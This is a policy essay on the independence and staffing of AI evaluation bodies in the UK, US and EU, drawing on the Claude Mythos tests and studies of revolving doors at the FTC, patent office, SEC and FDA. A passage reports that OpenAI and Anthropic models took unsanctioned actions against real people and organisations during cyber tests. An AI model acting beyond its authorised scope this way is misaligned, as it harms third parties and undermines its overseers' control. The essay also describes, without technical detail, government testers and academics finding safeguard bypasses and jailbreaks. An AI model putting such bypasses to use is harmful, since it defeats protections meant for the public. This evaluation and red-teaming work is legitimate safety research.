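The best-known people to leave for companies were leaders and politicians. Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, now heads beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. When she stepped down, Insurance Journal (2025) noted that she had reached the agreements that let the centre test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release. She left about two weeks after President Trump took office, a common time for a Biden appointee to leave, and nothing suggests that she gave Anthropic easier terms in the hope of a job.

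Clifford helped build the taskforce that became the UK institute. In January 2026 ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) still listed him as vice-chair of the institute's external advisory board. In September he joined Anthropic to run its relations with governments outside North America. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, had already become a senior adviser to the company.

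All three went to Anthropic, but three famous people are a poor sample. Newspapers rarely report it when an engineer changes jobs, and none of the three bodies seems to publish how many of its staff came from AI companies or left for them.

### Rules on shares and later jobs

Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, invested in Anthropic early on. When he took charge of the taskforce in June 2023, he agreed to sell his holdings in companies within its scope. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) records that he sold his stakes in Anthropic and two other AI companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He also arranged not to profit personally from a fourth, Stability AI.

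The agreement fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, whenever the sale took place. Otherwise he would have profited from any rise in Anthropic's value while he was chair, including a rise that followed a good test result. The New York Times put the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and reported in May 2026 that it could soon reach $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake he had kept might have grown as much as 225-fold, minus dilution from any new shares issued since.

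He still has business interests in technology. He is a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, though he has agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. He must also stay out of purchasing decisions that involve companies he has a stake in, and keep what he learns as chair from his outside interests.

By contrast, Clifford could keep his existing shareholdings while he was a government adviser, but the UK government told him not to change their size without written permission. If he got permission to sell, the department's top official could decide whether he kept any gain made since his appointment.

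For former ministers, the main restrictions apply after they leave office. ACOBA, the committee that then vetted their new jobs, set terms for Sunak's role at Anthropic in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025). For two years from his last day in office, he could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, advise the company on government contracts or initiate contact with the government on its behalf. He left office in July 2024, so those conditions ended in July 2026. The only condition with no end date is the ban on using privileged information.

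Clifford's move to Anthropic tested a different safeguard, recusal. He had planned to work for the company while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder that buys AI services from it. The business department had reviewed this plan and agreed that he could step back from any ARIA business that raised a conflict. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter sent to the AI minister on 4 September by Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest. Three days later Clifford announced that he would step down as ARIA chair, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

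TNW's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* stresses that nobody has alleged any impropriety. It also reports a practical objection from Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy. He thinks that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later argues for caution. Recusal at ARIA would not have addressed that objection. Onwurah asked to see the department's conflict assessment by 18 September, but no reply appears to be public.

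Much less is known about the people who run the tests. A researcher who leaves Google DeepMind for the UK institute may still own shares in Google's parent company. The institute does not seem to have said whether such a researcher must sell the shares or stay out of tests of Google's models.

### Claude Mythos in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to selected partners, mostly so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The New York Times reported that the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing.

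Other European bodies could only talk with Anthropic. Germany's cybersecurity agency learned something about how Mythos worked but could not test it, according to The Decoder. The AI Office was in touch with Anthropic through the EU's code of practice, though it is unclear whether they discussed Mythos.

The UK AI Security Institute published its results six days after the announcement, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

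A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from looking around to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to do so, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result is only weak evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

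The institute's simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but the institute could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten.

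The six days are a slightly misleading measure of speed, because they run from Anthropic's announcement and the institute's report does not give the date when testing began. The institute's preparation is better evidence of its technical capacity. It had built the simulations and run earlier models through them before Mythos arrived, so it could show at once how big the improvement was. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), or a billion for ten attempts. A body that had to design its tests and find the computing power after receiving the model would have taken months.

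Security engineers could presumably have built the networks without recruits from AI companies. Getting a model to perform at its best is closer to AI companies' everyday work, and Irving writes that he advised on this and on the statistics of evaluations. So at least one senior recruit from a company probably improved the institute's testing methods, though he does not say what he contributed to the Mythos tests.

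### Did the staff win the access?

The Mythos case is consistent with the idea that hiring from AI companies helps a government body get access to models, but there are other possible explanations. Britain has close intelligence ties with the United States, its institute had worked with Anthropic for years, and it had more evaluators than any other government body. The institute also cannot fine companies, while the AI Office was four months away from being able to. A company might prefer to show a dangerous model to a body that cannot punish it.

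Later events make staffing look less important. On 9 June Anthropic released two models based on the same underlying system. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and approved partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. A minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute had tested both before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access. The company could not check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

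Two weeks later, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a select group of large American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The controls ended on 30 June. While they were in force, the US government decided who could use the model, regardless of a foreign testing body's skills.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to the UK institute first, though comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic has not explained why. The Financial Times first reported this, and TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises its story. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist in line with the Trump administration, and Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair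 Institute expected this to continue.

The UK institute had a new director by then, but there is no sign that it had lost the technical staff who tested Mythos in April. It had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release the previous week, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. If staff quality determined access, Anthropic and OpenAI should have made the same decision. Personal connections did not determine access either, since Clifford joined Anthropic within days of the release.

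The EU, which had less testing experience, gained access in the same month. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September after discussions between Anthropic and the Commission. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had already reported the plan on 1 June. ENISA still did not have Mythos 5.1, so Europe was no better off than Britain for that version.

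Good staff probably help an evaluation body keep its access to a company's models, because the company gets something useful in return. But they cannot guarantee access when the company or its government has other reasons to refuse.

### What testers get to see

Companies' agreements with the UK and US evaluation bodies can provide considerable access. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both bodies could test early versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, and models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. They also received internal documents on how the safeguards worked and which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about. At critical times, they talked with Anthropic every day.

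The US centre first reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, then added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, whose terms the centre had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Developers often give the centre models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

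The UK institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models, according to The New York Times, and the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Not knowing how a model was trained limits what even an excellent tester can find out. If a model behaves well, for instance, the tester may not be able to tell whether the company trained it on something very like the test.

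| | UK institute | US centre | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary cooperation | Voluntary agreements | The AI Act, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Testing before release | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | The law applies mainly to models on the EU market |
| What it can see | Models with and without safeguards, and documents on the safeguards | Much the same, with classified testing | Technical documents, the model and, on request, source code |
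| If a company refuses | The institute can do nothing | The centre can do nothing, but other agencies can restrict the model | The AI Office can impose a fine |
| Who sees the findings | Companies and government, with some published | Companies and government, with mostly Chinese models in public | Mainly the Commission and the company |

The AI Office has the strongest formal position. It does not depend on companies' goodwill for access, so hiring from companies should help it less with getting access and more with knowing what to demand. Its powers may not help much, though, if a company offers a model like Mythos 5.1 only to a few partners outside Europe. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 through talks, and there is no public sign that the AI Office has yet used its power to evaluate a model directly.

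American access is also less voluntary than the agreements suggest. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the export controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, a large share of computing power for testing and research, and staff to work alongside them. Some of this built on earlier cooperation, but Anthropic made these public promises just after the government had shown it could shut down the company's best models. That probably influenced the promises more than who worked at the US centre did.

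The centre is short of money and people, so the promised free computing power and expert help would let it do more tests. But they could also make it less independent, because it would be examining a company's model with the company's staff present and, in some cases, on computing power the company had supplied.

In August, five members of the US Senate (2026) complained that the process behind the June decisions was opaque and unpredictable. They asked the administration which agencies evaluate a model's risks and which make the decisions, and whether independent outside experts could take part.

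### The capture argument

"Capture" means that a public body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to check. The UK institute isn't a regulator, so capture there would be fairly subtle. Its staff might choose easier tests, hold back an awkward result, or let a company use their work as an endorsement.

The institute's dependence on AI companies for access to models may threaten its independence more than its staff's ties to those companies, which people worried about this usually raise first. It needs the companies' permission to do its main job, and would even if none of its staff had ever worked for one. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights and wants mandatory tests, said after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

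The government is also a potential customer. In February 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic that covered the use of Claude models in public services and Anthropic's security research with the institute. ACOBA describes the agreement as non-binding. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute changed its name and retreated from work on bias in the same month. Ministers had their own political reasons for those changes, though the timing looks bad.

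Staff hired from companies may also bring the companies' assumptions with them. When Irving left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, because they had the best access to models. He now calls that a "bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks groupthink and shared habits keep companies' safety work within a fairly narrow range. If other recruits arrive with the same assumptions, an institute could overlook the same things as the companies, even if no one is trying to please them. Irving, however, changed his mind while working for the government.

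The usual reply is that people without this background could not run the tests, and there is decent evidence for it. Anthropic says British and American government testers found a way around its safeguards that was serious enough for it to redesign them instead of just fixing the one flaw. It says the testers' combined knowledge of security and machine learning was useful. According to Parallel Parliament, the AI minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the UK institute had found many vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. Anthropic and the minister both benefit if the partnership looks good, but a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

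Outsiders can do some of this work. The New York Times mentions Italian academics who used poetry to get bomb-related instructions out of a model. Government testers had already examined Fable 5 when researchers at Amazon found the bypass that led to the June export controls. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and Amazon is its business partner, so the case is limited evidence of what independent researchers can do. Outsiders also usually get a model only after release and with its safeguards on. To test it earlier, they need the company's trust or a law that gives them access.

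The reply also fails to address the capture argument, which is about whether former company staff are willing to upset AI companies. It shows that they are competent, but a body could have excellent testers who never publish anything a company dislikes.

### Signs that would tell the two apart

An independent body should sometimes publish findings that companies would rather keep quiet. The April report on Mythos does not show this kind of independence, because its main result suited Anthropic. The company had said the model was too dangerous to release, and a government body then found it better at hacking than any model it had tested before.

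In August, the UK institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its own cyber tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). This is some evidence of independence, because the announcement embarrassed both the companies and the institute, which had to change how it ran its tests. A body captured by the companies might well have kept the incidents private. However, both companies had already disclosed incidents of their own in July, which made the news less damaging.

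Four weeks later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. This may not have been punishment, since the same statement named OpenAI, which still let the institute test its next model. If Anthropic did withhold the model in response, that would be a sign of the institute's independence and also of how much a body with no legal powers can lose by acting independently.

A member of the House of Lords said in June that the UK institute had found ways around Fable 5's safeguards before launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not dispute this. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing by the two governments and others had found no "universal jailbreak", a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. These accounts could both be true, since a trick that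 unlocks one narrow answer is not universal. To judge whether the flaws warranted concern, an outsider would need the institute's report to the company, with the severity of each flaw.

Anthropic announced that researchers at the US centre had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That summary may be fair, but the centre has published no assessment of an American model since 2024, so the public learned the centre's view from the company whose product it had tested. Anthropic would have had no reason to announce a finding that the safeguards were weak.

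Delayed or softened reports would be another sign of capture, but to find them someone would need to compare drafts with published versions and see what companies asked the testers to change. None of the three bodies seems to publish such material. The British government will not say which models the UK institute has been allowed to test. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, and the minister declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament). Outsiders therefore cannot count the tests that never led to a report, or check the claim that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model a company had kept from the institute.

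Unequal treatment of companies is only slightly easier to look for. For its Mythos report, the UK institute ran the main recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI through the network simulation on equal terms, with ten attempts each and the same token limit. All nine models compared came from those two companies. The institute may have left out Google, xAI and Meta because their models were weaker, because they did not offer them, or for some other reason. In the American case, the obvious difference in treatment is between Chinese and American models, and the government ordered much of it.

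The most direct check would be to compare individual testers' work with their careers, such as by checking whether testers who later joined a company had evaluated its models more leniently. But neither the UK institute's Mythos report nor the US centre's announcement of its 40 evaluations names individual testers.

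## Measured effects of staff background in older agencies

Unlike AI evaluation bodies, older American agencies publicly record who made each decision. Patent notices carry the examiner's name, court dockets list the government's lawyers, and transcripts show how each member of a drug committee voted. Researchers have compared these records with officials' later jobs and financial ties. They have studied mixes of professions less, and the best-known study on that subject is a book from 1980.

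### Lawyers and economists at the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition law, and both lawyers and economists work on its cases. In *Regulatory Bureaucracy*, Robert Katzmann compared how the FTC chose its antitrust cases before and after 1968. Pitofsky, then an FTC commissioner, reviewed the book in *Agency Structure, Case Selection, and Public Policy* (1981) and agreed with much of it.

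Before 1968 the FTC mostly waited for letters of complaint, many of them forwarded by congressmen. It brought many "conduct" cases, which were fairly small and aimed to stop a particular business practice. From the late 1960s its staff looked for industries dominated by a few firms and brought "structural" cases against them.

Katzmann attributed part of this change to the two professions' career incentives. Lawyers' prospects seemed to depend on trial experience, so they wanted cases to prosecute. Conduct cases suited them because the results came fairly quickly, whereas a structural case could easily outlast a lawyer's time at the agency. Economists believed their prestige and later careers depended on a reputation for opposing needless interference in markets. They therefore asked what would change if the FTC won, and often opposed cases that protected small firms from more efficient rivals.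 If the FTC was going to sue anyway, they preferred a structural case because they thought punishing conduct left the market as it was. As economists gained influence over the choice of cases, the FTC brought more structural cases.

Cases under the Robinson-Patman Act fell from about 89 percent of the FTC's competition cases in 1960–64 to 57 percent in 1965–69 and 6 percent in 1975–79, according to Pitofsky. The act bans some forms of charging different customers different prices.

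But much else changed in those years. The FTC got new leaders after two critical outside reports, its antitrust budget at least doubled, and it set up new planning offices. Only 20 of the antitrust bureau's 170 lawyers in 1975 had been there before 1970. Katzmann studied one agency and had no comparison group, so he could not measure how much of the shift came from the economists.

Pitofsky also doubted the career explanation. Many economists were leaving for consulting firms that valued litigation experience, so they had much the same reason as lawyers to want trials. He accepted that economists had changed which cases the FTC brought, whatever their motives. Their questions made the lawyers think their proposals through. But a structural case against the big oil companies, begun in 1973, took 12 to 14 percent of the antitrust budget for almost a decade, and after all that time it was still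 at an early stage of gathering evidence.

The FTC had employed economists long before these changes. They wrote influential reports but had little part in developing cases, so the change was mainly in their position within the agency. Later work also suggests that economists' position matters. Ellig and Konieczny, in *The Organization of Economists in Regulatory Agencies*, concluded that grouping economists in one unit can make their analysis better and more independent. Ellig had an interest in the question, since he had been chief economist at the Federal Communications Commission, which had recently created such a unit. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Agency Economists* (2019) also considers a hybrid, with economists in the office that writes the rules and a central economics office that reviews the work. An AI body could do the same with psychologists, putting some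 on testing teams and having others review every team's plans.

Politics may matter more than either profession. Coate (2002), in *A Test of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied mergers that the FTC evaluated between 1983 and 2000. His results supported a model in which the president sets the agenda within limits acceptable to Congress. Staff may still affect decisions, but these results make a change in decisions after an election poor evidence that they do.

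### Patent examiners and their future employers

Examiners at the US patent office decide whether inventors get patents. Many later join law firms that file applications for inventors, where they can earn considerably more. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked 1,023,669 applications to the examiners who decided them and to those examiners' later employers.

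Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The lower estimates allow for some examiners being generous to everyone and some firms filing better applications. The patent office also assigns applications almost at random within each specialist group, so examiners had little chance to pick easy ones from a favourite firm.

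Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's decision with a simple equation:

*y* = θ*x* + η + ε

Here *y* is how much protection the examiner gives a firm's application, and *x* is how much the examiner wants to work for that firm. The other two terms cover how much protection the examiner thinks the firm deserves. One of them, η, causes difficulty because it is the part of that opinion that may be connected with wanting the job. For example, an examiner who saw several excellent applications from one firm might both approve them and come to admire the firm. Capture means that θ is greater than zero, so wanting the job increases the protection even after allowing for η.

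Nobody can observe *x* directly, so they tried several ways around the problem:

- Examiners who later left were also more generous to firms in the same postcode area as their eventual employer. The increase was 6.2 to 11 percent. These firms had not hired them but were plausible employers.
- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old university, and many went on to work in that area. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. They had chosen their universities before they saw any applications, so the applications could not have caused the preference.

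Patent quality also counts against the explanation that examiners' future employers simply submitted better applications. Later patents cited the patents that examiners granted to these firms 21 to 27 percent less often, the opposite of what one would expect from better applications. In an appendix, Tabakovic and Wollmann add that examiners removed fewer of these firms' claims (the parts of a patent that define what it protects), though some of those estimates shrink when extreme values are limited.

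The study can't show what any individual examiner was thinking, and it found no evidence of explicit deals. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) argue that officials and firms can exchange favours for jobs without such deals, by watching what happened to others and following the industry's norms. An anti-corruption investigator would find very little evidence of this kind of exchange.

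### Why securities lawyers were tougher

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American financial markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) follows 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms.

When these lawyers' cases ended in damages, the damages were larger. Penalties should have been smaller if the lawyers had been going easy on defendants to please future employers. The lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC were tougher still. Damages were 28 percent higher for lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work than for those who joined a typical firm. Criminal proceedings and charges against the chief executive were also somewhat more likely.

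However, lawyers who later joined specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington or if the firm already employed many former SEC staff.

The study's main weakness is that the SEC doesn't publish the investigations it drops, so deHaan and colleagues could not see whether lawyers did companies favours by never bringing cases against them. Better lawyers may also win more and attract better offers, though the result held after the researchers adjusted for experience and education. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, did not dispute the findings. But he told The New York Times, in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, that a single study could not track every way the revolving door might affect the SEC.

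The prospect of a better job was therefore associated with leniency among patent examiners and toughness among SEC lawyers. The most likely reason is that their future employers benefit from different kinds of work. A patent firm's clients want patents, so a generous examiner helps the firm immediately. A firm that defends companies against the SEC may want to hire a formidable prosecutor. The prosecutor's skill is also easy to see in a public court case, whereas a patent examiner makes a long series of small decisions that busy supervisors mostly pass with little scrutiny, and an approval is weak evidence of the examiner's ability.

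Tabakovic and Wollmann also compared how the same patent examiner treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers with each other. An SEC lawyer could be tough in general and still soft on one particular firm. But this can't fully explain the different results, because examiners who later left also granted patents to firms in general at a rate 4.4 to 4.6 percentage points higher, while departing SEC lawyers were, if anything, tougher overall.

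Other research supports the idea that firms hire former officials partly for what they know. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, firms appoint 10.3 to 28.9 percent more former regulators, relative to the average, after the rules governing those firms become considerably stricter. However, a firm facing stricter rules might also hire former regulators for their contacts at the agency.

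Much less research covers people moving the other way, from industry into government, which is the bigger concern at the AI bodies for now. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers hired from private firms and the rest, using data on 195 pairings of a lawyer and a case. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, considered the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive. They worried instead about capture through the cultural biases that heads of SEC divisions might bring with them, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025). Such biases could keep a division head from ever thinking of investigating certain firms, even if the division's lawyers win large damages in the cases they are assigned.

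### Financial ties and votes on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve particular drugs. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, collected the transcripts of 221 committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict.

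Only 76 meetings had a suitable vote on a drug. The comparison of members with and without ties had to exclude unanimous votes and meetings where nobody had a conflict, which left 23 meetings. At those meetings, members with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one. For ties to a competitor the ratio was 1.20, although one might expect those members to oppose a rival's product. For ties to the drug's own maker it was 0.74, but that estimate is based on 11 meetings and is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

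Excluding members with conflicts would not have reversed the result of any meeting in the sample Lurie and colleagues studied. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the FDA's supporters took this as proof that its conflict rules were working, although leading critics of the agency had done the study. But Lurie and colleagues also describe a 2005 meeting, held too late for their sample, at which a committee considered three anti-inflammatory drugs. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent among members without conflicts. Without the votes of the members who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

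*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members over 15 years. Bias depended on whether a member had financial ties only to the drug's maker. These members' odds of voting in the maker's favour were 1.49 times those of members with no ties. For members who sat on advisory boards solely for the maker, the odds were 4.97 times those of members with no ties. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no clear bias.

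Odds ratios make differences in voting sound larger than they are. If 60 percent of members without ties voted for a drug (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 1.49 would raise that to about 69 percent, and 4.97 would raise it to about 88 percent. Even the larger difference might not be caused by the money, because a company may choose advisers who already like its drug.

Researchers still disagree about how much advisers' conflicts of interest matter. In January 2015, RAPS's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees* reported on a paper arguing that conflicts hardly change the outcome of votes. The FDA can also ignore its advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that the agency usually followed them. When the two disagreed, the agency was more likely than its advisers to favour approval.

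These studies are all about money, and none tests whether a committee with more statisticians or more patients votes differently. Adding members from outside science does not necessarily make a committee more independent. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At about 11 percent, the group's donors included the maker of the drug under review. The study did not test whether these ties affected votes.

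### Results that might carry over to AI

The FTC result probably applies best to bodies whose staff help choose what they test. Machine-learning researchers build their reputations on new technical results and psychologists on experiments with people, so each group has a career reason to propose its own kind of work. At the US centre, the government assigns many of the topics, so staff have less scope to act on those preferences.

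It is harder to say whether AI testers would behave more like patent examiners or SEC lawyers. Their likely future employer is often the company whose model they are testing, rather than a law firm that represents it, which gives them a reason to be lenient. But AI companies also pay people to break their models' safeguards, and finding a serious flaw is a good way to show that skill. Testers might therefore search very hard for flaws and then describe them gently in public. A study that only counted flaws would miss this softer public description.

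The drug studies suggest asking whether a panel member has ties to one AI company or to several. To make that clear, disclosure rules need to require members to name the companies. In 2002 the FDA told committee members to state whether a conflict involved the drug's maker or a competitor, but not to name the competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that the share of competitor conflicts in which members named the company fell from 54 percent to 1 percent.

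The exact percentages should not carry over to AI evaluation. A patent examiner makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, whereas each AI evaluation may involve a new model, new tests and a new team. The available numbers are also very different.

| Setting | Decisions or tests | Public record names the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Patent applications | 1,023,669 | Yes |
| Votes on drug committees | 15,739 | Yes |
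| SEC civil cases | 284 | Yes |
| US centre's evaluations, to May 2026 | More than 40 | No |
| Models evaluated by the UK institute, to November 2024 | 16 | No |

### How a study of AI evaluators could work

In a hypothetical study, an institute runs 40 evaluations and randomly assigns machine-learning researchers to lead 20 and social scientists to lead the other 20. The assignment is random because managers would otherwise give the persuasion tests to the psychologists. The outcome is whether each team's report raises a serious concern.

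Suppose the researchers' teams raise a concern in 8 of their 20 reports (40 percent) and the social scientists' teams do so in 10 of theirs (50 percent). The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −21 to +41 points. The data would be consistent with the social scientists' teams raising concerns much more often than the researchers' teams, or considerably less often.

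The usual formula for the number of evaluations needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates in the two groups. It gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of significance. With rates of 40 and 50 percent, *n* is about 385, so the study needs 770 evaluations. At 20 a year, that would take more than 38 years.

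Copying the patent study would be even harder. Suppose five testers work on each of the 40 evaluations, giving 200 records, and testers who later join an AI company account for a tenth of those, or 20. If these testers and the models are both spread evenly across five companies, only four records would show someone judging a future employer. In the patent data, examiners who later left handled about 72,000 applications.

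A cheaper experiment could avoid part of the problem. An institute could give 30 evaluators, 15 from each background, the same 100 transcripts of model tests and ask them to mark the serious ones. If the share each evaluator marked typically differed from their group's average by about 10 percentage points, the study could just about detect a 10-point gap between the groups. It would measure only judgement, since someone else would already have chosen the tests. The organisers could also leave the company's name on a random half of the transcripts to test whether former employees are more lenient when they know the model is from their old company. Few institutes are likely to have 15 social scientists to spare, so several would probably have to pool their staff.
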